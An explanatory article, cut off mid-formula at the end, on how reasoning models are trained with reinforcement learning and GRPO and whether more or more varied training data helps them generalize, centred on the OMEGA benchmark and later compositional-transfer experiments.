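# Why language models trained by reinforcement learning fail on unfamiliar problems, and whether more training data helps

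## How reasoning models are trained, and what makes a problem unfamiliar

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning, sometimes for thousands of tokens, before it answers. Most of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in mathematics, programming or logic, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this method successfully, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it.

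Reasoning models often do well on problems like those they were trained on and much worse on problems that differ. Whether more training data helps depends on what kind of data is added and how the new problems differ from the training problems. Both are easier to specify once it is clear how the models are trained.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model is good at continuing text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model that has only been pretrained is asked for the capital of France and may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

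In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts and worked answers, written by people or other models, and train the network to reproduce the answers. The network is still trained to predict the next token, but only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. For a reasoning model, the worked answers often contain whole chains of reasoning from a model already trained by reinforcement learning.

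The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a simple checking program. Lambert gives the example of a question about the sum of all primes below 20. The model can reason in any way, but it must put its final answer in a box. A short script compares the boxed number with 77 and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if not. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests.

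Not every model goes through the stages in this order. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained one version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, with no SFT, and that it alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning to train R1. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists and then merging them into one model; Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. "Base model" therefore means the model as it stood before the reinforcement learning under discussion, whatever training it had already received.

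The reward in RLVR depends on the final answer, and DeepSeek-AI deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning that comes before it. A chain that reaches the correct answer by a sound general method therefore gets the same reward as one that uses a trick specific to that type of question. RLVR can also go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, Lambert writes, whereas SFT usually goes over its data once or twice. The model therefore has many opportunities to pick up habits that work on its practice problems and little else.

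### GRPO step by step

Something has to turn the checker's verdicts into changes in the network. The common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to an older algorithm, PPO. PPO needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well the model should be expected to do. GRPO does without it and compares the model's answers with one another:

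1. Take one problem and sample a group of G answers from the current model, with enough randomness that they differ. DeepSeek-AI used 16 answers per problem for R1.
2. Run the checker on each answer, which gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Compute the mean and the standard deviation of the G rewards.
4. Give each answer an "advantage": (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
5. Adjust the network so that every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A limit on the size of the change keeps any one batch from moving the model too far.

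Suppose the model answers a problem 8 times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. When k answers out of G are right, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8, or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one answer had been right, it would have received about +2.65 and the seven wrong answers about −0.38 each, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when it is rarer.

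Learning here depends on differences in reward within the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. Leaving aside the limit in step 5, the update from one problem equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the right answers and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are right, 0.43 when two out of eight are right and 0.33 when one out of eight is right.

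Researchers disagree about whether to include the division in step 4. It gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, so a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. Lambert notes that this has a drawback, because the very hard problems include those where a single success among many failures is most valuable.

### Why a problem can stop teaching

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the network does not change. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when p is 0.5, about 66% when p is 0.95 or 0.05, and about 92% when p is 0.99.

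Silent groups are common in real data. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that includes the success rates of the model Llama-3.1-8B. They found that 44% of groups would be silent with eight answers per problem, and 17% with 64. The model had solved 11% of the problems in either all or none of its 64 recorded attempts. If it would always solve or always fail those problems, their groups would be silent at any size.

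According to *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), all-wrong groups dominate early in training, while the model is weak, and all-right groups become dominant as it improves. *DAPO* (ByteDance and Tsinghua University, 2025) reports the same steady growth in problems that the model always gets right. The model therefore learns less and less from a fixed set of problems as training continues.

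More problems of a kind the model already solves add little training signal. Suppose a program generates algebra problems of one form, and a model already solves 99% of them. Its success rate will be about the same on a million new problems from that program. If the model attempts each problem eight times, roughly 92 groups of attempts in 100 will be entirely correct and provide no training signal. Most of the others will have seven correct answers and one mistake. The model may be using a general method or a narrow one, and the rewards will no longer show which, however many such problems the program generates.

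Developers have several ways to keep the training signal from disappearing. Many keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. *DAPO* discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups that contain both. Some problem generators raise the difficulty as the model improves. These methods make better use of the available problems, but they don't add new kinds of problems on their own.

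The arithmetic is the same for a model of any size, but a stronger model's success rate, p, will be close to 1 on most older training sets, so those sets stop providing a training signal sooner.

### Pass@k and what a model can already reach

Problems at the other end, where p is close to zero, raise a different difficulty. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a correct chain of reasoning that the model has actually produced. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives this as the reason to measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

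pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.02, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87. By the same formula, a group of 8 answers sampled during GRPO training has only a 15% chance of containing a correct one to learn from, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines pass@k for a whole test as the average of this quantity over the problems. Training can raise this average at small k while lowering it at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves five of them and never solves the other five. Pass@1 rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but pass@100 falls from almost 1 to 0.5 because the model can no longer solve half of the problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, from k = 1 to k = 256,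 for this reason.

Experimenters use pass@k to tell whether training made a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally or enabled it to solve new ones. These two effects look identical at k = 1. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, because the checker tests only the final answer. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has about a 63% chance of being right at least once in a thousand tries.

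*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting a measured success rate into the formula above consistently underestimates pass@k. The standard method is to sample at least k answers, count the correct ones, and compute the share of all possible selections of k answers from the sample that include at least one correct answer.

### Four ways for a problem to be unfamiliar

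A test problem is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training problems but is not identical to any of them. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from them in some stated way. The difference must be stated because any two problems differ somehow. Both labels are relative to a particular training set, usually the one used for reinforcement learning, so a problem can be OOD even if the pretraining text contained thousands like it.

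*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a mathematics benchmark, distinguishes three ways a problem can differ from those a model was trained on, drawing on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity. A change of subject is a fourth way.

Harder instances require the same method on a larger case. For example, a model trains on counting the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon can form, and is then tested on the same count in a twelve-sided figure.

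A problem can be unfamiliar because it combines skills that the model has practised only separately. For example, the model learns to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, in other problems, the roots of a polynomial. In the test, it must find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

Some problems need a new method because the one practised in training suits them poorly. In training, the model counts the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Splitting the count by the number of c's works well, since 40 words use three c's, 60 use two and 30 use one, for a total of 130. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters. Listing cases is impractical for large n. It is quicker to start with the 3^n words that unlimited copies would allow and subtract the three that repeat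 a single letter, since only those exceed the limit. The answer is 3^n − 3.

A problem can be unfamiliar because it comes from a different subject than the problems the model trained on. For example, a model trained on competition mathematics might be asked who bears a loss under a contract. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) uses this distinction to divide its tests into in-domain and out-of-domain.

The boundaries between kinds of unfamiliarity are not sharp. Going through cases works well for counting five-letter words but badly for fifty-letter words, so a harder instance of a problem can require a new method even when the wording stays the same. A legal question may differ from the training problems in subject, method and the combination of skills it requires, all at the same time. If a model fails on it, we can't tell from the score alone which difference caused the failure.

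### What "more data" can mean

Much of the data in controlled experiments comes from programs. A template is a program that generates many problems of one form by changing the numbers or objects in them. An environment also includes a way to check answers. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. Its simplest example generates lists of numbers to sort and checks the model's answer against the output of a sorting program.

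A generator like that never runs out, so the number of problems in a data set says little by itself. Starting from lists of five numbers, a developer could add data in four quite different ways:

| What grows | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from one template | A million other lists of five numbers | Form, method and difficulty |
| Harder problems from that template | Lists of fifty numbers | Form and, usually, method |
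| Templates or environments | Sudoku grids, integrals, routes through a network | Often the broad field of mathematics and logic |
| Subjects | Contract law, medical diagnosis, company accounts | Little beyond a checkable answer |

Data are homogeneous when many problems call for the same few methods, as in the top row of the table. Data diversity is the number of different kinds of problem in a data set. For example, a hundred problems from each of a hundred templates are much more diverse than ten thousand problems from one template, although both sets are the same size. Data coverage is the share of the problems a model will later face that its training data represent. A diverse data set can still leave out important problems that the model will face.

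The number of templates is only a rough measure of diversity. Sun and colleagues chose templates in which changing the parameters can change the solution method, unlike data sets where the method often stays the same when the numbers change. A model may learn more from one of their templates than from several of the other kind.

Models may fail on unfamiliar problems simply because they have had too little practice, in which case more problems from the same templates, or harder ones, should gradually close the gap. Or problems of a familiar form could stop providing a learning signal while the model's method still works only on a narrow range of problems, so that only new templates or new subjects would help. The kind of added data that helps may well differ between sorting a longer list and answering a question of law. Distinguishing these possibilities takes experiments that vary the kind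 of data, hold the amount of training fixed, and test the same model before and after training on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Most experiments with that degree of control use open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so it is unclear how far each result applies to stronger models.

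## Training on one type of mathematics problem: the OMEGA experiments

Sun and colleagues designed OMEGA to train a model on one narrow kind of mathematics problem and then test it on problems that differ from it in a known way. Large collections of mathematics problems mix topics and difficulties, which makes it hard to tell which training problems caused a model to improve. Each OMEGA training set comes from a single template, or from two when the test requires combining skills. Training produced large gains on practised problems and, in most cases, much smaller gains on related ones. Sun and colleagues also warn against fixing each failure with more data, although their runs mostly did not test this.

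### Matched training and test problems

OMEGA has 40 problem templates in six areas: arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic and puzzles. Each template has difficulty levels set by a quantity such as the size of a matrix or the number of letters to arrange. Programs compute the answers. The problems require about as much mathematical knowledge as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, though many are closer to one step of a competition problem than to a whole one.

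Sun and colleagues use the term "exploratory generalization" for success on harder versions of a problem type the model has practised. In one template, the model must find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. The numbers have 4 to 7 digits at level 1, 10 to 12 at level 2, and 25 to 30 at level 5. Euclid's algorithm works at every level. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. Higher levels only require more and longer divisions.

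Compositional generalization means combining skills that the model practised separately. In one setting, the model practises finding the rank of a matrix (the number of its rows that are independent of one another) and, in other problems, the probability that a letter stays in place when a word is shuffled. In the test problem, a matrix has rows (a, b, c), (1, a, b) and (2, 1, a), where each letter is a whole number from 3 to 10, and the model must count how many of the 512 possible choices give a rank of exactly 3. The rank is 3 unless the determinant is zero, which happens only when a = 3, b = 4 and c = 7, so the answer is 511.

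Transformative generalization means dropping a practised method that no longer works well. In training, the model solves cubic equations by listing the fractions that could be roots and trying them. The test equation is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which has no rational root. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is quadratic in t⁵ and gives x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5).

### What the training runs changed

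Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO. Each training set had 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2, split evenly between templates when there were two, and the model sampled 64 answers per problem. The tests used 100 problems like those in training and 100 from level 3 of the same template. The tests of combined skills and new methods had only 20 to 50 problems each.

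Training helped a good deal on harder instances. Sun and colleagues report that accuracy rose by an average of 38 percentage points on familiar problems and 19 points on moderately harder ones. The best result was on Zebra Logic, a set of puzzles in which the model must work out from clues who lives in which house. Accuracy rose from 30% to 91% on puzzles of the practised size and to 83% on larger ones, so nearly all of the gain carried over.

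Results differed on other templates. In geometry, where the model started below 15%, it gained 31 points on familiar problems and 8 on harder ones. In one combinatorics template, the model has to count the ways to distribute a set of letters among boxes. After training on problems with up to 8 letters, it solved none of the problems with 9 or 10. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a second model with extra mathematical training, also solved none of them.

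To test combinations of skills, Sun and colleagues first checked whether the model had improved at each skill separately, and it often had. For example, accuracy rose from 13% to 69% on problems that involve counting the regions formed when a polygon with diagonals drawn in it is rotated and laid over the original. But accuracy typically rose by less than 6 percentage points on problems that required two practised skills at once, and it did not improve on the polynomial version of the greatest common divisor problem.

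Two pairs of skills did better, and for these Sun and colleagues replaced one or both of the training templates to see which mattered.

| Test problems | Templates in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting matrices of a given rank | Matrix rank, shuffled letters | 30% | 38% |
| | Matrix rank, patterns in words | 30% | 35% |
| | Greatest common divisor, shuffled letters | 30% | 29% |
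| | Greatest common divisor, linear equations | 30% | 12% |
| Counting rectangles in a polygon | Polygon rotation, patterns in words | 5% | 20% |
| | Polygon rotation, distributing letters | 5% | 10% |
| | Basic geometry, patterns in words | 5% | 7% |
| | Greatest common divisor, linear equations | 5% | 2% |

This comparison keeps the training method the same and changes only the kind of problem. The model improved with closely related templates but got worse with two unrelated ones, in one case falling from 30% to 12%. One or two test problems may account for the smaller differences in the table, but they are unlikely to explain a fall that large. Sun and colleagues also chose these pairs because they had shown notable gains, which tends to exaggerate their advantage.

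On problems that needed a new method, accuracy stayed low after training and was often 0%. It rose by 10 points in one geometry setting, but Sun and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it still used the practised method, and succeeded only on variants simple enough for that method to work.

In the unusual case of matrix rank, training raised accuracy on the practised problems by 56 percentage points but lowered it on the test problems from 70% to 40%. Each practised problem gave the model a matrix of specific numbers, which it could simplify row by row. One of the test problems instead describes a matrix of any size filled with ones and zeros like a chessboard. Its rows alternate between two patterns, so its rank is 2 however large it is. Sun and colleagues suggest that training strengthened the practised routine at the expense of alternatives. That is plausible, since GRPO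 rewards whatever works on the practice problems, but they ran each training setup only once and report no analysis of how the model's reasoning changed in this setting.

### Harder practice on greatest common divisors

OMEGA's most direct test of different training data uses the greatest common divisor template. In the first version of their paper, Sun and colleagues report that after training on levels 1 and 2, the model's accuracy rose from 6% to 10% on level 3 but stayed at 3% on level 5. When they trained on levels 1 to 4 instead, with numbers of up to 25 digits, accuracy on level 5 was still 3%.

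This result counts against the idea that a model needs only somewhat harder practice of the same kind. Accuracy did not change even though the gap between training and test problems had shrunk to a few digits and both used the same algorithm.

The experiment was narrow, though. Sun and colleagues say that every training set has 1,000 problems unless they specify otherwise, and they give no other size here. So they seem to have spread the same number of problems over more levels. Training on 10,000 problems, or for longer, might have given a different result. They also don't describe any training on level 5 itself. Such training could probably have produced some correct answers to reinforce. If the model had a 3% chance of solving each level 5 problem, about 86% of its groups of 64 answers would contain at least one correct answer.

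### The argument against patching failures with data

Sun and colleagues accept that targeted data could fix many of these failures. Their worry is that "such short-term fixes may obscure deeper, structural weaknesses in model reasoning". They put this in a couple of sentences and do not spell out the steps, but the argument seems to be:

1. After practising one form of problem, the model solves that form much better but improves little on combinations of skills, on problems that need another method, or on the hardest instances.
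2. A model that had learned the underlying skills would be able to extend and combine them, as mathematicians do.
3. So the model has learned patterns tied to its practice problems.
4. Training on the problems it fails would raise its scores on them by adding more patterns of the same sort.
5. The scores would then look better, but the model would be no better prepared for the next unfamiliar problem.

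If this is right, a high score after patching is misleading, because it measures how thoroughly developers covered the test rather than how well the model reasons. Sun and colleagues make the same point about scaling, and call for methods that can solve problems that more data or larger models alone cannot.

The experiments support the first step for the model tested, with Zebra Logic as a partial exception. Sun and colleagues hypothesize the third step, that reinforcement learning overfits to patterns within each skill. They contrast this with Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which combined ideas from several branches of geometry and topology. This is an odd comparison for a small model after a single narrow training run, and it leaves open what kind of training would have been enough.

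None of the OMEGA runs tests the last two steps. A test would train the model on the problems it had failed, give it another unfamiliar kind, and repeat. Scores on each new kind should start to rise over the rounds if each round of training builds part of a more general ability, and stay flat if it only adds an isolated pattern. Each OMEGA training set contains only one or two templates, so the experiments cannot show which of these happens. Sun and colleagues restricted the data deliberately, because a mixture would have hidden where any improvement came from.

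Sun and colleagues' own suggestions also rely partly on data. They write that finding new methods may require exposure to diverse problem-solving strategies in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. The first version of the paper also proposes introducing combined and unconventional problems gradually during training. Their objection is therefore better read as an objection to narrow, reactive fixes, which is compatible with the view that broader data would help.

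### Why a failure to transfer can have other causes

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that a model with the right skill would extend it to longer problems. A model can follow a correct general method and still fail on long problems because its mistakes add up. Euclid's algorithm takes about two divisions per digit on average, so roughly 10 at level 1 and 50 at level 5. If a model gets each division right 93% of the time and never catches its own errors, it will complete 10 divisions without a mistake 48% of the time, but 50 divisions only about 3% of the time. Raising its accuracy per division to 95% would increase its success rate on 50 divisions only to 8%. These accuracy rates are made up, and real divisions get harder as the numbers get longer, but the example shows that a model could score 3% while using a correct method imperfectly.

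Some evidence from a much larger model counts against this explanation. Sun and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix rank problems. As the matrices grew, the share of its reasoning devoted to calculation fell from about 65% to under 40%, and guesses about the answer replaced it. The calculations it did carry out were, if anything, more accurate on the larger matrices. At least on this template, then, R1 seems to have stopped calculating, which accumulated slips would not explain. Sun and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the steps, and did not repeat the analysis on the 7-billion-parameter model they trained.

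In the training runs, Sun and colleagues capped each answer at 6,336 tokens. They roughly estimate that working through the letter-distribution problems step by step takes about 3,600 tokens at level 3, 8,900 at level 4 and 14,000 at level 5. A model that did everything correctly would therefore reach the cap before finishing at levels 4 and 5, but the cap doesn't explain the zero at level 3.

Some of the combined problems also seem to need more than the two practised skills. To count the matrices of rank 3, it helps to write the determinant as an equation in three unknowns and look for whole-number solutions, or to check 512 cases without losing track. Practice at simplifying a grid of given numbers doesn't prepare the model for either method. In another setting, the model practises measuring distances in circle constructions and counting where two graphs cross. It is then asked when a circle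 of radius 4, whose centre moves along the curve (t, t²), first touches the horizontal axis. The answer is t = 2, because the centre must be at height 4, and finding it hardly requires either practised skill. A model that fails on problems like these may lack some third skill or may be unable to combine the two it has, and its score would be the same in both cases. On programming tasks built for a similar test, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports 60–70% success on several unseen combinations, so the weak results in OMEGA don't apply to combining skills in general.

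The zeros on problems that need a new method are even harder to interpret. If the model could solve a tenth of all such problems, a test of 20 would include none of them about one time in eight. A test can also contain problems that are too hard for any model of that size. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested a different 7-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on puzzles, on 100 of OMEGA's transformative problems, with 32 attempts at each. The model could already solve 42 of the problems before that training, and no version of it solved another 34, so only about 24 could show any effect of training. A score that stays at zero on problems like those 34 shows a limit of the model, but it isn't a reason to prefer one kind of training data over another.

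Even without these complications, we should expect training on one type of problem to produce narrow results, because the reward does not favour a general method over a trick. A model would fail on unfamiliar problems if its architecture prevented it from learning general methods, or if it could learn them but its training did not favour them. The OMEGA runs fit both explanations, so they do not show that the architecture is the cause.

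### What happened when other researchers changed the data or the model

Later work on the same benchmark gives some reason to think that the failures depend on training. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) first trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters to imitate worked solutions to puzzles. They kept the number of solutions fixed but varied how many models the solutions came from, from one to five. They then applied reinforcement learning on OMEGA's training problems and tested the resulting models on 265 of its compositional problems. The model that had learned from five sources solved 46.4% of them within 64 attempts, against 37.4% with one source. When the solutions covered 399 kinds of puzzle, the model solved 47.2%, against 34.0% with 16 kinds.

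So the model got better at solving unfamiliar combinations when the preparatory data became more varied, without any increase in quantity. Adding more kinds of puzzle was not enough, since with a single source the wider set did slightly worse. The advantage of using several sources was also much smaller on a single attempt, averaging 3 to 5 points. The extra sources may have helped because some of them wrote better solutions, not because they were different. With one training run per condition, the evidence is only suggestive.

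Sun and colleagues' tests of the leading models of early 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini did very well at the lowest levels, but their accuracy fell towards zero as the problems became more complex. On the letter-distribution template, they solved no problems at level 6, even with dozens of attempts at each. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues reported a similar decline on puzzles.

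Scores on OMEGA have since risen considerably, including for open models. *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, a model card from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where some of OMEGA's creators work, gives 19.2% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 47.7% for Qwen 3 32B. The two models are about the same size, so most of the difference presumably comes from how Alibaba trained them, including training the newer one to reason at length. Ai2's own Olmo 3 Think 32B rose from 43.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 50.8% at the end of training. These models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and OMEGA's original scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do. Narrow practice may well still produce narrow gains in a strong model, because the reward works the same way, but the OMEGA experiments did not test that. The model card also gives only one score for the whole benchmark, so the improvement may have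 come mostly from problems that familiar methods can solve.

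## Two experiments in which trained skills did carry over

OMEGA's training problems never required the model to use two skills together, and Sun and colleagues found little improvement on test problems that did. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspect that the lack of practice in combining skills explains the poor result. They trained a model on combinations of two skills, and it then solved some problems that combined three and four. *RL Grokking Recipe*, by a team that includes four of OMEGA's seven authors, examines whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it had never solved in many attempts.

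### Practice with pairs of invented functions

Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 short functions that transform a string of characters. One removes repeated neighbours, so that "hello" becomes "helo", and another puts brackets around every character. The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so a model can't infer what they do from their names.

In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, all 25 functions one at a time. They showed the model a function's code and had it work out the output for a given string. They then kept about 116,000 correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining text, so it had to remember what each function did from its name.

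In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names, and the reward depended only on the final string. Yuan and colleagues trained it on some of the functions and tested it on the others. A test problem such as func_2(func_16(x)) therefore used functions that the model had learned individually but never practised combining. One version of the model trained on 50,000 single-function problems, another on 50,000 two-function problems, and a third on 25,000 of each. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning, a form of SFT in which the model attempts the problems and trains on its own correct answers.

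| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

On problems with four functions, both versions of the model that had trained on pairs of functions reached about 15%, up from 1%. The single-function and pair runs used the same number of problems, so the difference came from the kind of problem.

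Accumulated mistakes on individual functions do not explain why the model failed after single-function training. It answered about 90% of single-function problems correctly, so applying the functions in turn with the same accuracy would have solved about 0.9² = 81% of the pairs and 0.9³ = 73% of the triples. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to three-function problems. Over half of the answers from the model trained on single functions ignored the nesting, and over a third misread it. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers ignored the nesting, and the most common failure was a mistake in working out a single function.

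Yuan and colleagues then tested the model on Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. They taught it the basic skills of Countdown by fine-tuning but gave it no reinforcement learning on the game. It solved 17% of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and a mixture of single functions and pairs raised it to 35%. With four numbers, the model trained on the mixture solved about 6%, while the others solved almost none. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely. Practice at combining skills on one task therefore helped on a quite different one, provided the model already had the basic skills for the new task.

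The comparison with SFT covers only rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers. This model rarely handled nesting properly, so it had few correct examples of nesting to learn from. SFT on worked solutions from another source might have done better.

### A game with partial credit

Manufactoria is a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. *RL Grokking Recipe* adapts it into a small programming language that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and introduces 14 families of new puzzles for it. In the family called HAS, a program must accept any tape that contains a given run of colours anywhere, such as blue, red, red, red.

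Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only fully correct programs, made no progress because the model produced none to reinforce.

The researchers therefore used a staged reward. In the first stage, a program's reward was the fraction of test cases it passed. A program that sorted six tapes out of ten correctly would score 0.6, so the programs in a group could earn different scores even when none was fully correct. Progress on this reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with well under 1% of programs fully correct. The researchers then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this "grokking", a term for generalization that appears suddenly after long training.

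The way GRPO works helps explain such a jump. With 16 answers per puzzle, if the model's success rate is 1%, about 15% of groups contain a correct answer. At a success rate of 10%, about 81% do. Each improvement therefore speeds up the next, and because the puzzles in a family share a method, success on one helps with the rest.

Partial credit did not work on a harder family of problems, PREPEND, in which a program must put colours at the front of a tape although the language can only add them at the back. The model's partial scores rose a little, but it never wrote a fully correct program.

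The researchers also tried easier puzzles in place of partial credit. After some basic training, one copy of the model practised on 560 puzzles about matching colour patterns, and another on 535 puzzles that treat the tape as a binary number. Both copies then trained on HAS. The copy that had practised matching patterns mastered it almost completely, while the other stalled at a low score. Since the two sets of puzzles were nearly equal in size and difficulty, pattern matching probably helped more because it uses a method close to the one HAS requires.

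### Transfer between simulation programs

For most of their transfer tests, the researchers used another task, in which the model writes a Python program to predict where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 easy problems from six families. Each family adds one complication, such as gravity, a rotating container or a second ball. Success again rose suddenly, after about 200 training steps.

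The model then solved 70–85% of new problems at the practised difficulty, 50–75% one level up, 15–50% two levels up and under 10% three levels up. Its success rate on unseen combinations of complications rose from near zero before training to the 60–70% mentioned earlier.

The model almost always failed when special starting conditions made the ball retrace the same path forever. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes these failures to the need to discover new mathematical regularities. That explanation is doubtful, because a correct simulator would follow a repeating path without having to recognize that it repeats. The model's programs may instead have had faults that these unusual cases exposed.

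### What practice at combining adds

In the string experiment, the model could combine skills only after it had practised combining, whereas in the bouncing-ball experiment it combined complications it had met only separately. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes the contrast with OMEGA to the nature of code, since a piece of program that moves the container and another that applies gravity can often sit side by side with few changes. Every training problem also required a complete simulation, so the model had practised fitting many parts together, though not these particular ones. Practice on the exact combination is therefore not always necessary.

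Practice on sequences of steps seems to matter more when the model has to carry out the steps itself and pass each result to the next. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using data structures such as lists and search trees. One version of each model practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, while another practised sequences of operations for the same number of training steps. Practice on sequences improved the handling of sequences and largely preserved or improved single operations, but practice on single operations did little for sequences. With mixed insertions and deletions, the pattern held in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from different developers. It also appeared in a small trial in which a model had to call one or several software tools.

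The benefit also extends to less artificial tasks and larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to the first becomes a quantity in the second. Reinforcement learning on these two-part problems, rather than on the original ones, raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter model. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than either and have probably practised many combined tasks already, so the same data might help them less.

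Practice at combining skills can also fail if the first problems are too hard. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts. It improved only if its earlier SFT had included two-part problems. They say this is in tension with the string experiment, where SFT covered only single functions. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs of functions, some of which their model could already solve. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found results that fit this explanation in three small models. Models that had mastered every part could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training, and a modest number of worked examples of combining the parts was enough to start learning.

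### New ability or better coverage?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught their model a new skill. Their main evidence is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Given enough attempts, the starting model largely caught up on problems with one or two functions. But on problems with five functions, the model trained on single functions and pairs led by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024.

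Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, offer stronger evidence, because they trained a small model from scratch and knew exactly what its pretraining contained. The model learned to rewrite strings one rule at a time, for example replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, which left too little room to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model began to merge rules, rewriting "bae" directly as "a", and it reused these shortcuts on other problems. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model had solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

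The other reading is that training on combinations simply covers more of what the test requires. He and colleagues give this a mathematical form. Suppose a combined task takes T steps, and the model makes an error on a fraction ε of the single steps it meets in practice. They prove that

chance of failing the combined task ≤ C × ε,

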